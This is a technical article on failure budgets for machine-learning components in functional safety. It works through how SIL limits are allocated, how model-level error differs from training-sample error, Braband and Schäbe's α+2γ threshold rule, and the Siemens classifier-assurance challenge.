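# Failure budgets for machine-learning components: separating the model's own error from error due to sampled training data

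## Failure budgets and the two sources of error in a learned component

A failure budget is the largest probability or rate of dangerous failure that engineers allow a safety system, together with the way they divide it among the system's parts. A dangerous failure leaves a safety function unable to prevent harm, as when a shutdown valve stays open or a detector misses a person on the track. Failure budgeting is part of functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with protective systems built from sensors, controllers and actuators. The field's general standard, IEC 61508, first appeared in 1998, and the railway, machinery, process and car industries have their own related standards. Civil aviation also uses failure budgets, under separate rules.

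A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from a model fitted to data, and it includes the processing before and after the model. It can fail because of two kinds of error. Model-level error is the error that would remain even if engineers fitted the chosen kind of decision rule on unlimited representative data. Training-sample error is the further error that results from fitting the real model on a finite sample, which may be small or unrepresentative. An engineer who gives the component a single number in a failure budget needs to know which of these errors the number covers.

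### From a hazard to a number

The work begins with a hazard analysis, in which specialists ask what could go wrong in the plant or vehicle, how often, and with what consequences. Someone then has to set the frequency above which the risk is unacceptable. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, notes that this is awkward because any threshold implies that some deaths or injuries are acceptable. Offshore oil and gas operators often tolerate the loss of a main safety function, such as the escape ways or the control room, once in 10,000 years. Railway engineers call the threshold a tolerable hazard rate. In aviation it is called a quantitative safety objective, and Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, puts it at one in a thousand per flight hour for effects that regulators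 class as minor.

Lundteigen's example is a tank in which the pressure exceeds the design limit once every five years. The owner tolerates this once in 10,000 years, so the protection has to make the event 2,000 times rarer. A single safety function could do this if it failed at most 0.0005 of the times the pressure rose. Two independent systems could also do it with looser limits, say 0.01 for an electronic shutdown function and 0.05 for a second system of another type, because 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005.

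These figures are probabilities of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that a safety function fails when a demand for it arises. Lundteigen uses PFD for functions that face less than one demand a year on average. For functions in frequent or continuous use, engineers count dangerous failures per hour (PFH) instead. IEC 61508 sorts both measures into four safety integrity levels (SILs):

| SIL | PFD, low demand | PFH, high or continuous demand |
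| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

There is no SIL 0. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* notes that the weakest limits in the standard are one dangerous failure in ten demands or in 100,000 hours. Some industries refuse to specify SIL 4, the strictest level, because they think nobody can build and run a function that good, but many railway signalling functions meet it. The tank's shutdown function, at 0.01, is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and Lundteigen takes the stricter level.

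The next step divides the 0.01 among the parts of the function, usually with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the unwanted event and works down through AND and OR gates to the failures that could cause it. Under an AND gate every input has to fail, so the probabilities multiply if the failures are independent. If they share a common cause, such as a frozen pipe that disables both protective systems, the true probability can be much higher than the product. Under an OR gate one failure is enough, and when the probabilities are small, the total is close to their sum. The sensor, logic and valve of the shutdown function are under an OR gate, because the function fails if any one of them fails.

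A system's other parts can exceed the failure budget before a learned component is added. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) lists hourly rates of dangerous failures that stay hidden until someone tests the part. Such a fault goes undetected for half the test interval on average, so a part's PFD is roughly its hourly rate times half the interval. (This ignores repair time and faults that the electronics report automatically.) With yearly tests, the pressure transmitter contributes 0.0022, the logic modules 0.0001 and the valve assembly 0.0092. The total is 0.0115, which is over budget. Testing the valve assembly every six months would halve its contribution.

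Suppose the designers now add a classifier between the transmitter and the logic, to tell a dangerous rise in pressure from a harmless fluctuation. The allocation could then look like this:

| Part | Hidden dangerous failures per hour | Test interval | Share of PFD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pressure transmitter | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 12 months | 0.0022 |
| Logic modules | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 12 months | 0.0001 |
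| Valve assembly | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 months | 0.0046 |
| Classifier | – | – | 0.0030 |
| Total | | | 0.0099 |

The classifier may miss three dangerous rises in a thousand. Its row has no hourly rate or test interval because the classifier fails differently from the other parts.

### How a model that never varies can have a failure probability

Hardware fails at random. *Random Failure*, an entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary that reproduces an ISO report, explains that nobody can predict an individual failure with certainty, but the rate may be predictable, which permits calculation. A systematic failure, of which a software bug is the usual example, occurs whenever a particular condition triggers a fault in the specification, design or manufacture. *Systematic failure* (2015), an entry in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the body that publishes IEC 61508, adds that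 engineers can reproduce such a failure by deliberately applying the same conditions. They can remove its cause only by changing the design or the procedures, not by repairing the part.

Safety engineers have traditionally calculated the probability of the first kind of failure and relied on a disciplined development process to reduce the second. IEC 61508 prescribes design and review techniques that become stricter as the SIL rises. According to Lundteigen, these techniques are meant to make the effect of systematic faults negligible. Aviation makes the same distinction. According to Pai, engineers have assigned numerical objectives only to hardware, while software receives a development assurance level, which sets how rigorous the development process must be.

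A trained model that has stopped learning falls on the systematic side. It does not wear out, and the same input always produces the same output, right or wrong. Engineers still dispute whether software of any sort may have a failure rate, and one proposal goes so far as to give learned software a share of the random-failure budget. The arithmetic itself is less contentious. What varies is the input, and Pai defines the failure probability of a model $f$ by adding up the probabilities of all the inputs on which it errs:

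$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

Here $\Pr(x)$ is the operating profile, the probability that the component receives input $x$ in use, and $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 if the model's answer to $x$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. For a failure *on demand*, the sum must include only demands, which for the tank are dangerous rises in pressure.

Suppose the classifier misses exactly two kinds of rise, one making up 0.2% of dangerous rises and the other 0.05%. Its failure probability is 0.0025, within the allowance of 0.003. If the plant then changes its production schedule and the first kind grows to 1%, the failure probability becomes 0.0105, more than three times the allowance, though the model has not changed. The failure probability therefore describes a model in a particular place and period. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*,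 uses a similar sum as an acceptance criterion and concedes that nobody can fully characterise the input distribution for tasks such as automated driving, so any measured failure rate is an approximation.

The classifier's 0.003 is also a different kind of quantity from the other entries in its column. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* explains that the standard's average PFD relates to hardware unavailability, which depends on proof tests and repair times, whereas the usual model for software assumes a constant failure probability at every demand. The two can still be added to estimate the probability that the next demand goes unanswered. However, maintenance cannot lower the classifier's failure probability in the way that more frequent testing lowers the valve's PFD.

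### Where a classifier's errors come from

Pai's sum assumes that each input has one correct answer, but often it doesn't. A dangerous rise and a harmless fluctuation can produce identical signals in their first seconds, and a distant object in fog may be a person or a post. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) separates two limits on computer vision: the signal can be ambiguous, and the learned system that interprets it is imperfect. To allow for ambiguity, we replace the 1 or 0 in the sum with the probability that the model's answer to $x$ is wrong. We call the resulting total error $R(f)$.

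This total splits into three parts. Let $R_0$ be the error of the best conceivable rule, which picks the likelier class for every input and errs only where the classes overlap. Let $f_F$ be the best rule in the family that the designers chose, and $\hat f$ the model that training produced. Then

$$R(\hat f) = R_0 + \big[R(f_F) - R_0\big] + \big[R(\hat f) - R(f_F)\big]$$

The first term is the overlap of the classes, the second the limits of the model family, and the third the effect of the training sample. The first two together make up the model-level error. (If the training procedure would overlook the best rule in the family even with unlimited data, that shortfall belongs with the model-level error as well.)

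In a simplified version of the tank example, with rough, illustrative numbers, the classifier receives only the speed of the pressure rise, sorted into four grades. Slow rises mostly come from a blocked outlet, and moderate ones mostly from a pump starting up.

| Speed of rise | Share of all disturbances | Chance that it is dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very slow | 70% | 0% |
| Slow | 10% | 90% |
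| Moderate | 10% | 20% |
| Fast | 10% | 100% |

The best possible rule raises the alarm for slow and fast rises and stays silent for the others. It errs on 3% of disturbances, all of them in the two ambiguous grades. Suppose the designers have instead chosen a simpler family of rules, which raise the alarm at or above a single threshold speed. The best rule in that family raises the alarm from "slow" upwards and errs on 9%, so the choice of family adds six percentage points of error.

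The second source of error is the training sample. Training picks the threshold that makes the fewest errors on 100 recorded disturbances. In about a third of such samples, harmless cases outnumber dangerous ones among the slow and moderate rises (with ties decided by coin toss), so training picks a rule that alarms only for fast rises. This rule errs on 11% of disturbances in use, and two of those percentage points are due to the training sample. In the other two thirds of samples, this source adds no error.

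The two rules differ by only two percentage points in total error, but by much more in how many dangerous disturbances they miss. Dangerous disturbances make up 21% of the total. The rule with 9% error misses none of these, because all its mistakes are false alarms, while the rule with 11% error misses more than half. A failure budget counts dangerous failures, so an engineer who fills it in from a classifier's overall accuracy may be wrong by any amount. $R_0$ is also not a lower bound on misses, since a classifier that always raises the alarm misses nothing. A limit on misses is therefore worth little without a limit on false alarms.

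In the same example, the error of one trained model differs from the average over all the models that such samples could have produced. Averaged over every possible sample of 100 disturbances, the chance of missing a dangerous rise is about 17%, but each individual model misses either none of the dangerous rises or 52% of them. The average is useful to a designer who has not yet collected any data, and it would describe a large fleet in which every plant trained its own model on its own sample. The owner of one tank wants to know which of the two kinds of model they have.

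More data fixes the problem if the sample was too small, but not if it was unrepresentative. With 10,000 disturbances from the same plant, training would almost never choose the worse rule. But suppose the recordings come from a test rig where outlets rarely block, so that slow rises make up 5% of the examples when they should make up 10%. On the rig, alarming only for fast rises is the best single threshold, with 6.5% error against 8.5% for the alternative. The more recordings the engineers collect there, the more likely training is to select this rule, which misses half the dangerous rises in the plant. With only 100 recordings, there is still about a three in ten chance that training happens to select the threshold that is right for the plant.

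The National Academies list several ways in which this happens in practice. Training data may leave out parts of the operating conditions, or come from a simulation that differs from reality. The mix of cases can also change, as when a hospital with many military veterans installs an imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients. Wrong labels and accidental regularities in the data do similar damage. For example, one system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. Burton traces a model's insufficiencies to limitations in the training data or the model architecture, which is close to the division used here, but does not quantify either.

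The training-sample error is easily confused with the generalisation gap, which is a model's generalisation error minus its error on the training data. Generalisation error is the expected error on new inputs from the operating conditions, and Pai shows that for a two-class model it equals the failure probability if every wrong answer counts as 1 and every right one as 0. The gap is the difference in one model's error between two sets of inputs, whereas the training-sample error is the difference between two models' errors on the same inputs. In a sample of 100, for example, the slow and moderate rises might include twelve harmless cases and eight dangerous ones. Training then selects the fast-only rule, which errs on 8% of the sample and 11% of disturbances in use, so the gap is three points, while the training-sample error is two. A bound on the gap limits how far the measured training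 error can be from the failure probability, but it does not show how much better the model would have been with more data.

### The doubt that remains after testing

Once trained, a model has a fixed but unknown failure probability. Engineers estimate it by testing, but they can run only a finite number of tests, so the estimate is uncertain. This test uncertainty is a property of the evidence and would exist even for a model with no training-sample error.

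The simplest case is a test in which nothing goes wrong. If the failure probability is $p$ and the test cases are independent draws from the operating profile, the chance that the model passes all $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$, which is never more than $e^{-np}$. The tester wants a flawless run to be unlikely, with a chance of at most $c$, if the model is in truth as bad as $p$ or worse. It is enough that $e^{-np} \le c$, and taking logarithms gives

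$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/c)}{p}$$

With $c = 0.05$, or 95% confidence, $\ln 20$ is almost exactly 3, so the tester needs about $3/p$ passed tests. The 95% describes the test procedure, in that a model with failure probability $p$ or more would pass all of these tests at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular model's failure probability is below $p$.

Under the rule, the tank's classifier, with its allowance of 0.003, must detect about 1,000 dangerous rises without a miss. If it misses one, the requirement increases to about 1,580 cases. Showing that a component meets the upper limit of SIL 4 for low demand, 10⁻⁴, requires 30,000 demands without a failure. The same reasoning applies to hours of operation. A PFH of 10⁻⁸ requires 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years, without a dangerous failure.

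The tank produces one dangerous rise every five years, so collecting even the thousand test cases from it would take 5,000 years. The engineers have to use a rig, a simulator or recordings from other plants instead, which brings back the problem of an unrepresentative sample, this time in the test data. The formula accounts only for the small number of test cases. If blocked outlets are as rare among those cases as they were on the rig, a flawless run supports a claim only about the rig. Replaying the same recordings adds no evidence, because a deterministic model gives the same answers each time.

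A valid test measures the finished model's failures, whatever their cause, so the result already includes both model-level error and training-sample error. An engineer who takes a failure probability of 0.003 from such a test and then adds an entry for the small training set counts the same failures twice. The result applies only to the model tested. If the engineers retrain it after a failure, the new model has a new failure probability, and the count of passed tests starts again from zero.

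## A left-right classifier with a failure budget of 0.05

In 2020 Jens Braband of Siemens Mobility, a maker of trains and signalling, and Hendrik Schäbe of the inspection company TÜV Rheinland proposed a way to assign a learned component its share of a failure budget. They argued that machine learning is mostly statistical model fitting. A model fitted to a sample makes errors with some probability, so part of the budget that a SIL allows for random dangerous failures has to go to the algorithm. The rest goes to the hardware, and the usual assessment is still carried out.

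The SIL comes from a risk analysis, as it would for any control system. Braband and Schäbe (2022) treat the controller as a black box at this stage in *Anwendung Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Bahntechnik für sicherheitsrelevante Anwendungen*, a later and less technical account. A nursing robot that hands out medicine would need a SIL, while an assistance system that a human can always override normally would not. Braband and Schäbe then divide the safety case into one part for the hardware and code and a harder part for the decisions. They expect the first part to be fairly easy because a trained network amounts to one formula that somebody has to program correctly. The decisions receive a share of the tolerable functional failure rate, which is the railway limit on how often a function may fail dangerously.

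Braband and Schäbe's reason for treating wrong decisions as random is weaker than the arithmetic they base on it. They call the AI non-deterministic, although they consider only models that engineers freeze before use. They also acknowledge that an error found in validation will recur with the same data, and probably with similar data, so it could be called systematic. They ask whether engineers may commission a system they know to be wrong on certain inputs, or must exclude those inputs or require a validation without errors. They suggest that engineers will probably have to tolerate some errors, and with them a certain hazard rate.

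### Anscombe's four data sets

Braband and Schäbe illustrate what can go wrong in model fitting with four data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. Each has eleven points. In all four, the mean of x is 9, the mean of y is 7.50, the correlation is 0.816, and the best-fitting straight line is y = 3.00 + 0.500x, but their graphs differ. In one, the points scatter loosely around the line. In another, they follow a smooth curve. In a third, ten points lie on a different straight line and one outlier tilts the fit. In the last, ten points share the same x value, so the eleventh alone determines the slope.

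A program that fits straight lines produces the same result each time, but that result is sensible only for the loose scatter. Braband and Schäbe list requirements for railway AI that guard against the cases where it is not. The data must be representative of the operating environment, which must not change afterwards. There must be clear rules for outliers. The model must be flexible enough to approximate the true decision function without overfitting, that is, without learning accidental features of the sample.

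The error on the curved data set is model-level, since a thousand more points from the same curve would leave the straight line just as wrong. The outlier is harder to categorize. If it is a recording mistake, it causes training-sample error and the engineers should delete it. If it comes from a rare but real condition, deleting it may remove a case the safety function exists to handle.

### Two populations and a threshold

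The worked example in the 2020 paper is about as simple as a classifier can be. Objects belong to one of two populations, "left" and "right", and the classifier receives one measurement of each object. The measurements of left objects follow a normal distribution with mean $m_L$ and standard deviation $\sigma_L$. Those of right objects follow another, with a higher mean $m_R$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R$. The classifier answers "left" below a threshold $z$ and "right" above it. Its two error probabilities are

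$$\alpha = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{z-m_L}{\sigma_L}\right), \qquad \beta = \Phi\!\left(\frac{z-m_R}{\sigma_R}\right)$$

where $\Phi(u)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $u$. The first is the chance that the classifier takes a left object for a right one, and the second is the chance of the opposite mistake.

Suppose the first mistake is the dangerous one, as it would be if left objects were red signals and right objects green ones. Then $\alpha$ is a probability of failure on demand, each left object being a demand, and $\beta$ is the rate of false alarms. Raising the threshold reduces $\alpha$ and increases $\beta$. If the engineers knew all four parameters, there would be no training-sample error and the remaining errors would come from the overlap of the populations. (When the spreads differ, the best rule can need two thresholds, so the choice of a single one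 may add a little.)

The parameters are unknown, so the classifier has to learn them by computing the mean $\hat m_L$ and standard deviation $s_L$ of a sample of $n$ left objects, and the same for the right ones. An engineer who put these estimates straight into the formulas would ignore the chance that the sample was misleading. A sample that was too tightly bunched would produce too low a threshold, and the formula for $\alpha$ would not account for this.

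Braband and Schäbe therefore replace each estimate with a confidence bound on the unfavourable side. A confidence bound is a limit computed from the sample that, over many repetitions of the sampling, falls on the wrong side of the true value with a small chosen probability $\gamma$. For the dangerous error, the unfavourable side is a higher left mean and a larger left spread, because both put more left objects above the threshold. For false alarms, it is a lower right mean and a larger right spread.

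The paper's text describes the bounds this way, but its formulas 12 and 13 do the reverse for the means. They give a lower bound for $m_L$ and an upper bound for $m_R$, which moves the populations apart and makes the classifier look better than the data justify. The correct bounds for the dangerous error are

$$m_L^{+}=\hat m_L+t_{n-1,\,1-\gamma}\,\frac{s_L}{\sqrt n}, \qquad \sigma_L^{+}=s_L\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{n-1,\,\gamma}}}$$

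Here $t_{n-1,\,1-\gamma}$ is the $1-\gamma$ quantile of the Student t distribution and $\chi^2_{n-1,\,\gamma}$ is the $\gamma$ quantile of the chi-squared distribution, both with $n-1$ degrees of freedom.

### The rule α + 2γ at SIL 1

For a SIL 1 function, the probability of failure on demand must not exceed 0.1. Braband and Schäbe allocate 0.05 to the hardware and 0.05 to the algorithm. The algorithm's share must cover $\alpha$ plus the chance that a bound used in their calculation is wrong. They use two bounds, each wrong with probability $\gamma$, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most $2\gamma$. As an example, they choose $\alpha = 0.025$ and $\gamma = 0.0125$, so that $\alpha+2\gamma = 0.05$.

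The authors stop at this split, but the threshold that it requires follows directly. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.96 standard deviations with probability 0.025, so the threshold has to be $m_L^{+}+1.96\,\sigma_L^{+}$. Measured in sample standard deviations above the sample mean of the left objects, this is

$$k=\frac{z-\hat m_L}{s_L}=\frac{t_{n-1,\,0.9875}}{\sqrt n}+1.96\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{n-1,\,0.0125}}}$$

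With 20 left objects, the t value is 2.433 and the chi-squared value is 7.92. Uncertainty in the mean adds 0.54 and uncertainty in the spread raises 1.96 to 3.04, so the correct threshold is 3.58. If the engineers used the paper's printed bound for the mean, they would subtract 0.54 instead and get 2.49. The correct threshold falls to 2.56 with 100 objects and 2.13 with 1,000, and it would be 1.96 if the mean and spread were known exactly.

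A higher threshold causes more false alarms. Suppose the right mean is five standard deviations above the left, the spreads are equal, and the sample matches the population. A threshold at 1.96 then misclassifies 0.1% of right objects, and one at 3.58 misclassifies almost 8%. On a railway, the additional errors would be trains stopping at green signals because the training sample was small.

### Comparison with an exact prediction interval

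For normal data, statisticians have an exact answer to a closely related question. A prediction interval is a range that will contain the next observation with a stated probability, once the uncertainty of the estimated mean and spread is included. The engineers can ask for the threshold that the next left object will exceed with probability 0.05, counting both the luck of the sample and the luck of the draw. It is

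$$k_{\text{pred}}=t_{n-1,\,0.95}\sqrt{1+\frac1n}$$

For 20 objects, the threshold is 1.77 standard deviations, compared with 1.645 when the parameters are known. Estimating the two parameters therefore raises it by only about an eighth of a standard deviation.

| Left objects in the sample | Threshold under α + 2γ = 0.05 | Left objects missed, averaged over samples | Exact prediction threshold for 0.05 |
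| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 3.58 | 0.12% | 1.772 |
| 100 | 2.56 | 0.6% | 1.669 |
| 1,000 | 2.13 | 1.7% | 1.647 |
| Parameters known | 1.96 | 2.5% | 1.645 |

With 20 objects, the rule produces a classifier that misses about one left object in 800 on average, a rate about 40 times lower than the one in 20 its budget allows.

Part of this excess comes from using separate bounds for the mean and the spread, which Braband and Schäbe say they do to keep the computation simple. A combined bound needs a threshold of only about 3.0 to give the same 97.5% confidence that the classifier misses no more than 2.5% of left objects. Another part comes from the fixed split of the budget. As the sample grows, the uncertainty about the parameters disappears, but the rule still reserves half of the algorithm's budget for it. With 1,000 objects, it would be better to set $\alpha$ at 0.045 and $\gamma$ at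 0.0025, which lowers the threshold from 2.13 to 1.90.

The remaining difference is in purpose. The prediction threshold keeps the miss rate for left objects at 0.05 on average over all possible training samples, but individual classifiers can be worse. With samples of 20, nearly four in ten classifiers would miss more than 5% of left objects. An engineer who has to vouch for one particular classifier may reasonably want stricter assurance, as the owner of a single pressure tank would, and that requires a higher threshold.

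### Adding a lack of confidence to a failure probability

The sum $\alpha+2\gamma$ looks like a category mistake, because $\alpha$ is the share of demands on which a classifier fails, whereas $\gamma$ is the share of repeated samplings in which a statistical method gives a wrong bound. Braband and Schäbe acknowledge the problem. They write that reading $\gamma$ as the probability that the true value lies outside the bound is a Bayesian interpretation, not a frequentist one. It therefore needs an appropriate prior, a probability distribution for the parameters before any data are collected.

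In one sense the sum needs no prior at all. Consider the whole process before anyone has drawn the sample: the engineers collect data, set the threshold, and then meet one left object. Either one of the bounds is wrong, which happens with probability at most $2\gamma$, or both hold, and then the classifier misses the object with probability at most $\alpha$. So

$$\Pr(\text{miss}) \le \alpha + 2\gamma$$

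This statement is correct for the process as a whole, but loose, because it treats a classifier trained on a misleading sample as if it missed every left object.

Once the sample exists, the engineers want a probability for the classifier they actually have, and this requires a prior. For normal data, a conventional prior is uniform over the mean and the logarithm of the standard deviation. With this prior, each true parameter lies beyond its bound with probability exactly $\gamma$, so the authors' interpretation is valid. But the same prior also gives the probability that the next left object exceeds any given threshold, using the same formula as the prediction interval. Somebody who accepts the Bayesian interpretation can therefore set the threshold at 1.77 and doesn't need $\alpha+2\gamma$, which is only an upper bound on a probability that is easy to compute exactly.

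Neither reading accounts for how failures cluster. A hardware allowance of 0.05 mostly describes separate breakdowns in separate units. The 0.025 that the rule sets aside for misleading samples describes a single event: a bad sample is drawn, and the classifier then misses more left objects than intended on every train that carries it. If an operator runs a hundred trains with this classifier, all of them have the problem or none do. The sum is therefore good enough for estimating the expected number of accidents, but a poor guide to the chance of a very bad year. Multiplying the figures for two trains, or for two channels on one train, would also be wrong, because both use the same model and their failures are not independent.

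### SIL 4 and the assumed tail

Braband and Schäbe note that the limit for SIL 4 is 0.0001 and leave the calculation to the reader. If the algorithm is again allotted half of this limit, its budget is 0.00005, and the same proportions give $\alpha = 0.000025$ and $\gamma = 0.0000125$. The multiplier rises from 1.96 to 4.06. With 20 left objects, the threshold is 11.35 sample standard deviations above the mean, which is hardly usable. With 100 it is 6.12, and with 1,000 it is 4.61.

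Surprisingly, a thousand labelled examples, which a student could collect in a week, appear to be enough for the strictest integrity level in the standard. But the two populations have to be far apart. If their means were five standard deviations apart, a threshold of 4.61 would turn about 35% of right objects into false alarms. To hold both kinds of error to the same limit, the means would have to be 8.1 standard deviations apart if the parameters are known, and about 9.2 if they are estimated from 1,000 examples of each kind. Some sensors can probably separate two conditions that well, so this requirement alone does not rule the method out.

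The result depends on assuming a normal distribution. If the limit were exactly right, one left object in 40,000 would lie beyond 4.06 standard deviations, so a sample of 1,000 would most likely contain none. The data would then provide no direct evidence about the tail, where the dangerous failures occur. The formula covers the tail by extending the normal curve from the observations in the middle.

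The mean and standard deviation can be right while the shape of the distribution is wrong, as with Anscombe's data, and a small departure from normality is enough to break the calculation. Suppose 999 in 1,000 left objects follow the assumed distribution, but one in 1,000 comes from a disturbed condition, such as a dirty lens, that makes the spread five times as large. About 18% of these disturbed objects exceed a threshold of 4.61, so the classifier misses roughly 0.00018 of all left objects, more than three times its budget. More than a third of samples of 1,000 would contain no disturbed object, and in most of the others the one or two present would look unremarkable.

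Without any assumption about the shape of the distribution, the engineers have to rely on counting. Suppose they again split the budget equally, with 0.000025 for the failure probability and 0.000025 for the confidence shortfall, the chance that a worse classifier would have passed the test. The formula for a test without failures then gives about 424,000 left objects, all of which must be classified correctly. The split that needs the fewest objects reduces this to about 270,000. An analogue of the prediction interval needs far fewer. If the engineers set the threshold at the highest of $n$ left measurements, the next one exceeds it with probability $1/(n+1)$, whatever continuous distribution the measurements follow. Keeping the average failure probability at 0.00005 therefore takes about 20,000 examples, twenty times the thousand that sufficed under normality.

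At SIL 1 the assumption hardly matters. An equal split of 0.05 needs only about 150 passed tests, and the highest-measurement method needs 19 examples. The choice of distribution becomes important only when there is too little data. Braband and Schäbe reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They expect tests and operating experience to suffice for low levels such as SIL 1, and analytical proof to be necessary above that. They argue, citing the computer scientist Judea Pearl, that such a proof works only with a sensible model of how the data arise. They think this will be easier for sensor data whose structure follows from physics. In the left-right example, the assumption of a normal tail would have to be justified from knowledge of the sensor, because the sample cannot show whether it holds.

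Resampling and simulation are of limited help. Braband and Schäbe point out that drawing new samples from the original data mostly reproduces the original sample. A model fitted to the data can generate any number of simulated cases, but if the tail of the model's distribution is wrong, the tail of the simulated data will be wrong too.

### Two ways out and a challenge

The 2020 paper offers two ways to avoid needing this much mathematics for a single threshold. The first is to give the AI a task with no critical consequences, so that it needs no SIL, though a risk analysis has to confirm this. The second is to have a conventional electronic system check every dangerous decision and block dangerous reactions. That system must be simple enough to assess and have the required SIL.

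In the second arrangement, the failure budget covers the checker instead of the learned component. This works where a simple device can detect a dangerous decision. For instance, a speed limiter can stop a learned controller from driving too fast, however the controller works. The arrangement is much less useful when the task is recognition. A device that could reliably detect when a classifier had mistaken a red railway signal for a green one would have to read the signal itself, which would make the classifier unnecessary.

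The paper ends with a research challenge for anyone who cannot use either option. Someone receives a set of two-dimensional points, which an unknown rule divides into two classes, and may choose any classification method. The challenge is to determine which assumptions would allow a safety argument that satisfies an established standard such as IEC 61508, and how to check those assumptions in practice.

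Siemens posed this problem as a game in a 2021 student contest. An assessor secretly chooses a region of the unit square and a probability distribution, draws points from the distribution, and labels them red inside the region and green outside. A safety expert receives the labelled points, trains a classifier, and must state an upper bound on the probability that it will misclassify the next point. Labelling a red point green is the dangerous mistake. The labels are correct and the classes do not overlap, so the best conceivable rule would make no errors, and any error comes from the model family or the sample. Siemens suggested that a bound of one in 1,000 might be enough for some safety-related uses, but that critical ones would need much lower bounds.

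Braband, who sat on the jury, reported the outcome in 2022. Teams from 18 universities in 15 countries submitted 32 entries, covering practically every known type of model. The target was one dangerous misclassification in 1,000, and no team could justify a bound that low. In more than half of the cases, the classifier did worse on fresh data than its team had estimated. A few classifiers met the target in practice or came close, but some of them did so only by raising an unacceptable number of false alarms. Ecosyste.ms' *Siemens Mobility’s AI Dependability Assessment Challenge*, a catalogue page for research software, describes an entry whose estimates were far above the target. Its neural network was trained especially to avoid the dangerous mistake and chose the safer label when unsure. The students estimated its misclassification rates at no more than 15.23%, 8.63% and 5.45% on the three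 data sets, but said these figures were not guaranteed.

Braband's explanation is that the classic bounds add to the validation error a term that shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so making that term ten times smaller takes a hundred times as much data. He considered this hopeless for high safety requirements unless the engineers make further assumptions. That seems too pessimistic for the contest's own target. A classifier that labelled 3,000 fresh red points without a mistake would meet the target of one error in 1,000 at 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule that Braband and Schäbe give for flawless tests. The contest guaranteed the independent draws, stable distribution and correct labels that the rule requires. The teams probably had trouble because their classifiers made mistakes near the boundary and the smallest data set had only about 1,000 points in all. Braband's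 pessimism is justified for SIL 4, where even a flawless test needs hundreds of thousands of points.

Researchers outside the contest have also tried the problem. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, trained a neural network on the challenge data and divided the unit square into 250 × 250 cells. For each cell, they estimated how likely the next point is to fall there and how often the network would misclassify a random point in the cell. They multiplied these two estimates and summed the results over all cells to get a misclassification probability of 0.00489, with a 97.5% upper bound of 0.00490. This probability is about five times the contest target, but the two are not directly comparable because it covers both kinds of mistake.

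The bound is also hard to believe because the network got 1.8% of its test points wrong, almost four times the bound. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the network's robustness: its answers seldom change when a point moves slightly. The difference may instead come from how the method treats cells that contain no data. It takes the network's majority answer in each of these cells as the truth, assuming that the network beats random guessing in every cell. If the network gets a whole empty cell near the boundary wrong, the method counts that cell as right. The narrow margin between the estimate and the bound is also doubtful. The published table gives a variance of 0.000004, which would put the bound near 0.009. The stated bound makes sense only if that entry is actually a standard deviation.

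Another assumption is that the cells are smaller than the shortest distance between a red and a green point, so that no cell contains both colours. Zhao and colleagues estimated this distance from the data as 0.004013. But the contest rules allow the red and green regions to touch. If they do, the true distance is zero, and the observed distance keeps shrinking as points are added. In two data sets that the researchers made themselves, the observed distance was 0.0044 where the points were sparse and 0.0020 where they were dense.

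An extended version, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), uses the same example and explains more fully where the budget comes from. Engineers would build a fault tree from a hazard analysis, try different allocations, and retrain the model until it met its share, rather than halving a SIL limit. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that the assumption of representative data may fail in practice, since developers usually collect balanced training sets in which rare classes are more common than in use. They suggest correcting for this with unlabelled records of real operation, which are cheaper to obtain than labelled ones. This answers part of the challenge's question about checking assumptions, but it does not help with the empty cells, where somebody still has to supply the correct labels.

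Braband kept secret how the contest data was generated so that others could keep trying, and the wider question still seems to be open. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), a study of railway applications, finds that existing standards do not fully address AI and that railways do not currently use it for functions that need the higher integrity levels. Much of a driverless railway needs those levels. On the Copenhagen Metro, the interlocking that keeps trains off conflicting routes is SIL 4, and even train door management is SIL 3, two levels above the function in Braband and Schäbe's example.

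## Functional safety standards and the objection to failure rates for software

Most functional safety standards assign software no failure rate, so Braband and Schäbe's proposal to reserve part of a random-failure budget for an algorithm departs from normal practice. Many safety engineers would call it a mistake, and their objection predates the current wave of machine learning. They argue that software fails systematically, so developers should find and remove its faults, and that any number for the faults that remain is guesswork.

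### Rigour in place of a rate

Under IEC 61508, the hardware of a safety function has to meet the numerical limit of its SIL, while the software has to reach a systematic capability, a grade from 1 to 4 for how well its developers guarded against design faults. Tables in Part 3, which covers software, rate development techniques from "highly recommended" to "not recommended" at each SIL. A team that follows the tables and satisfies an assessor can claim that its software is fit for SIL 3 without estimating how often it fails.

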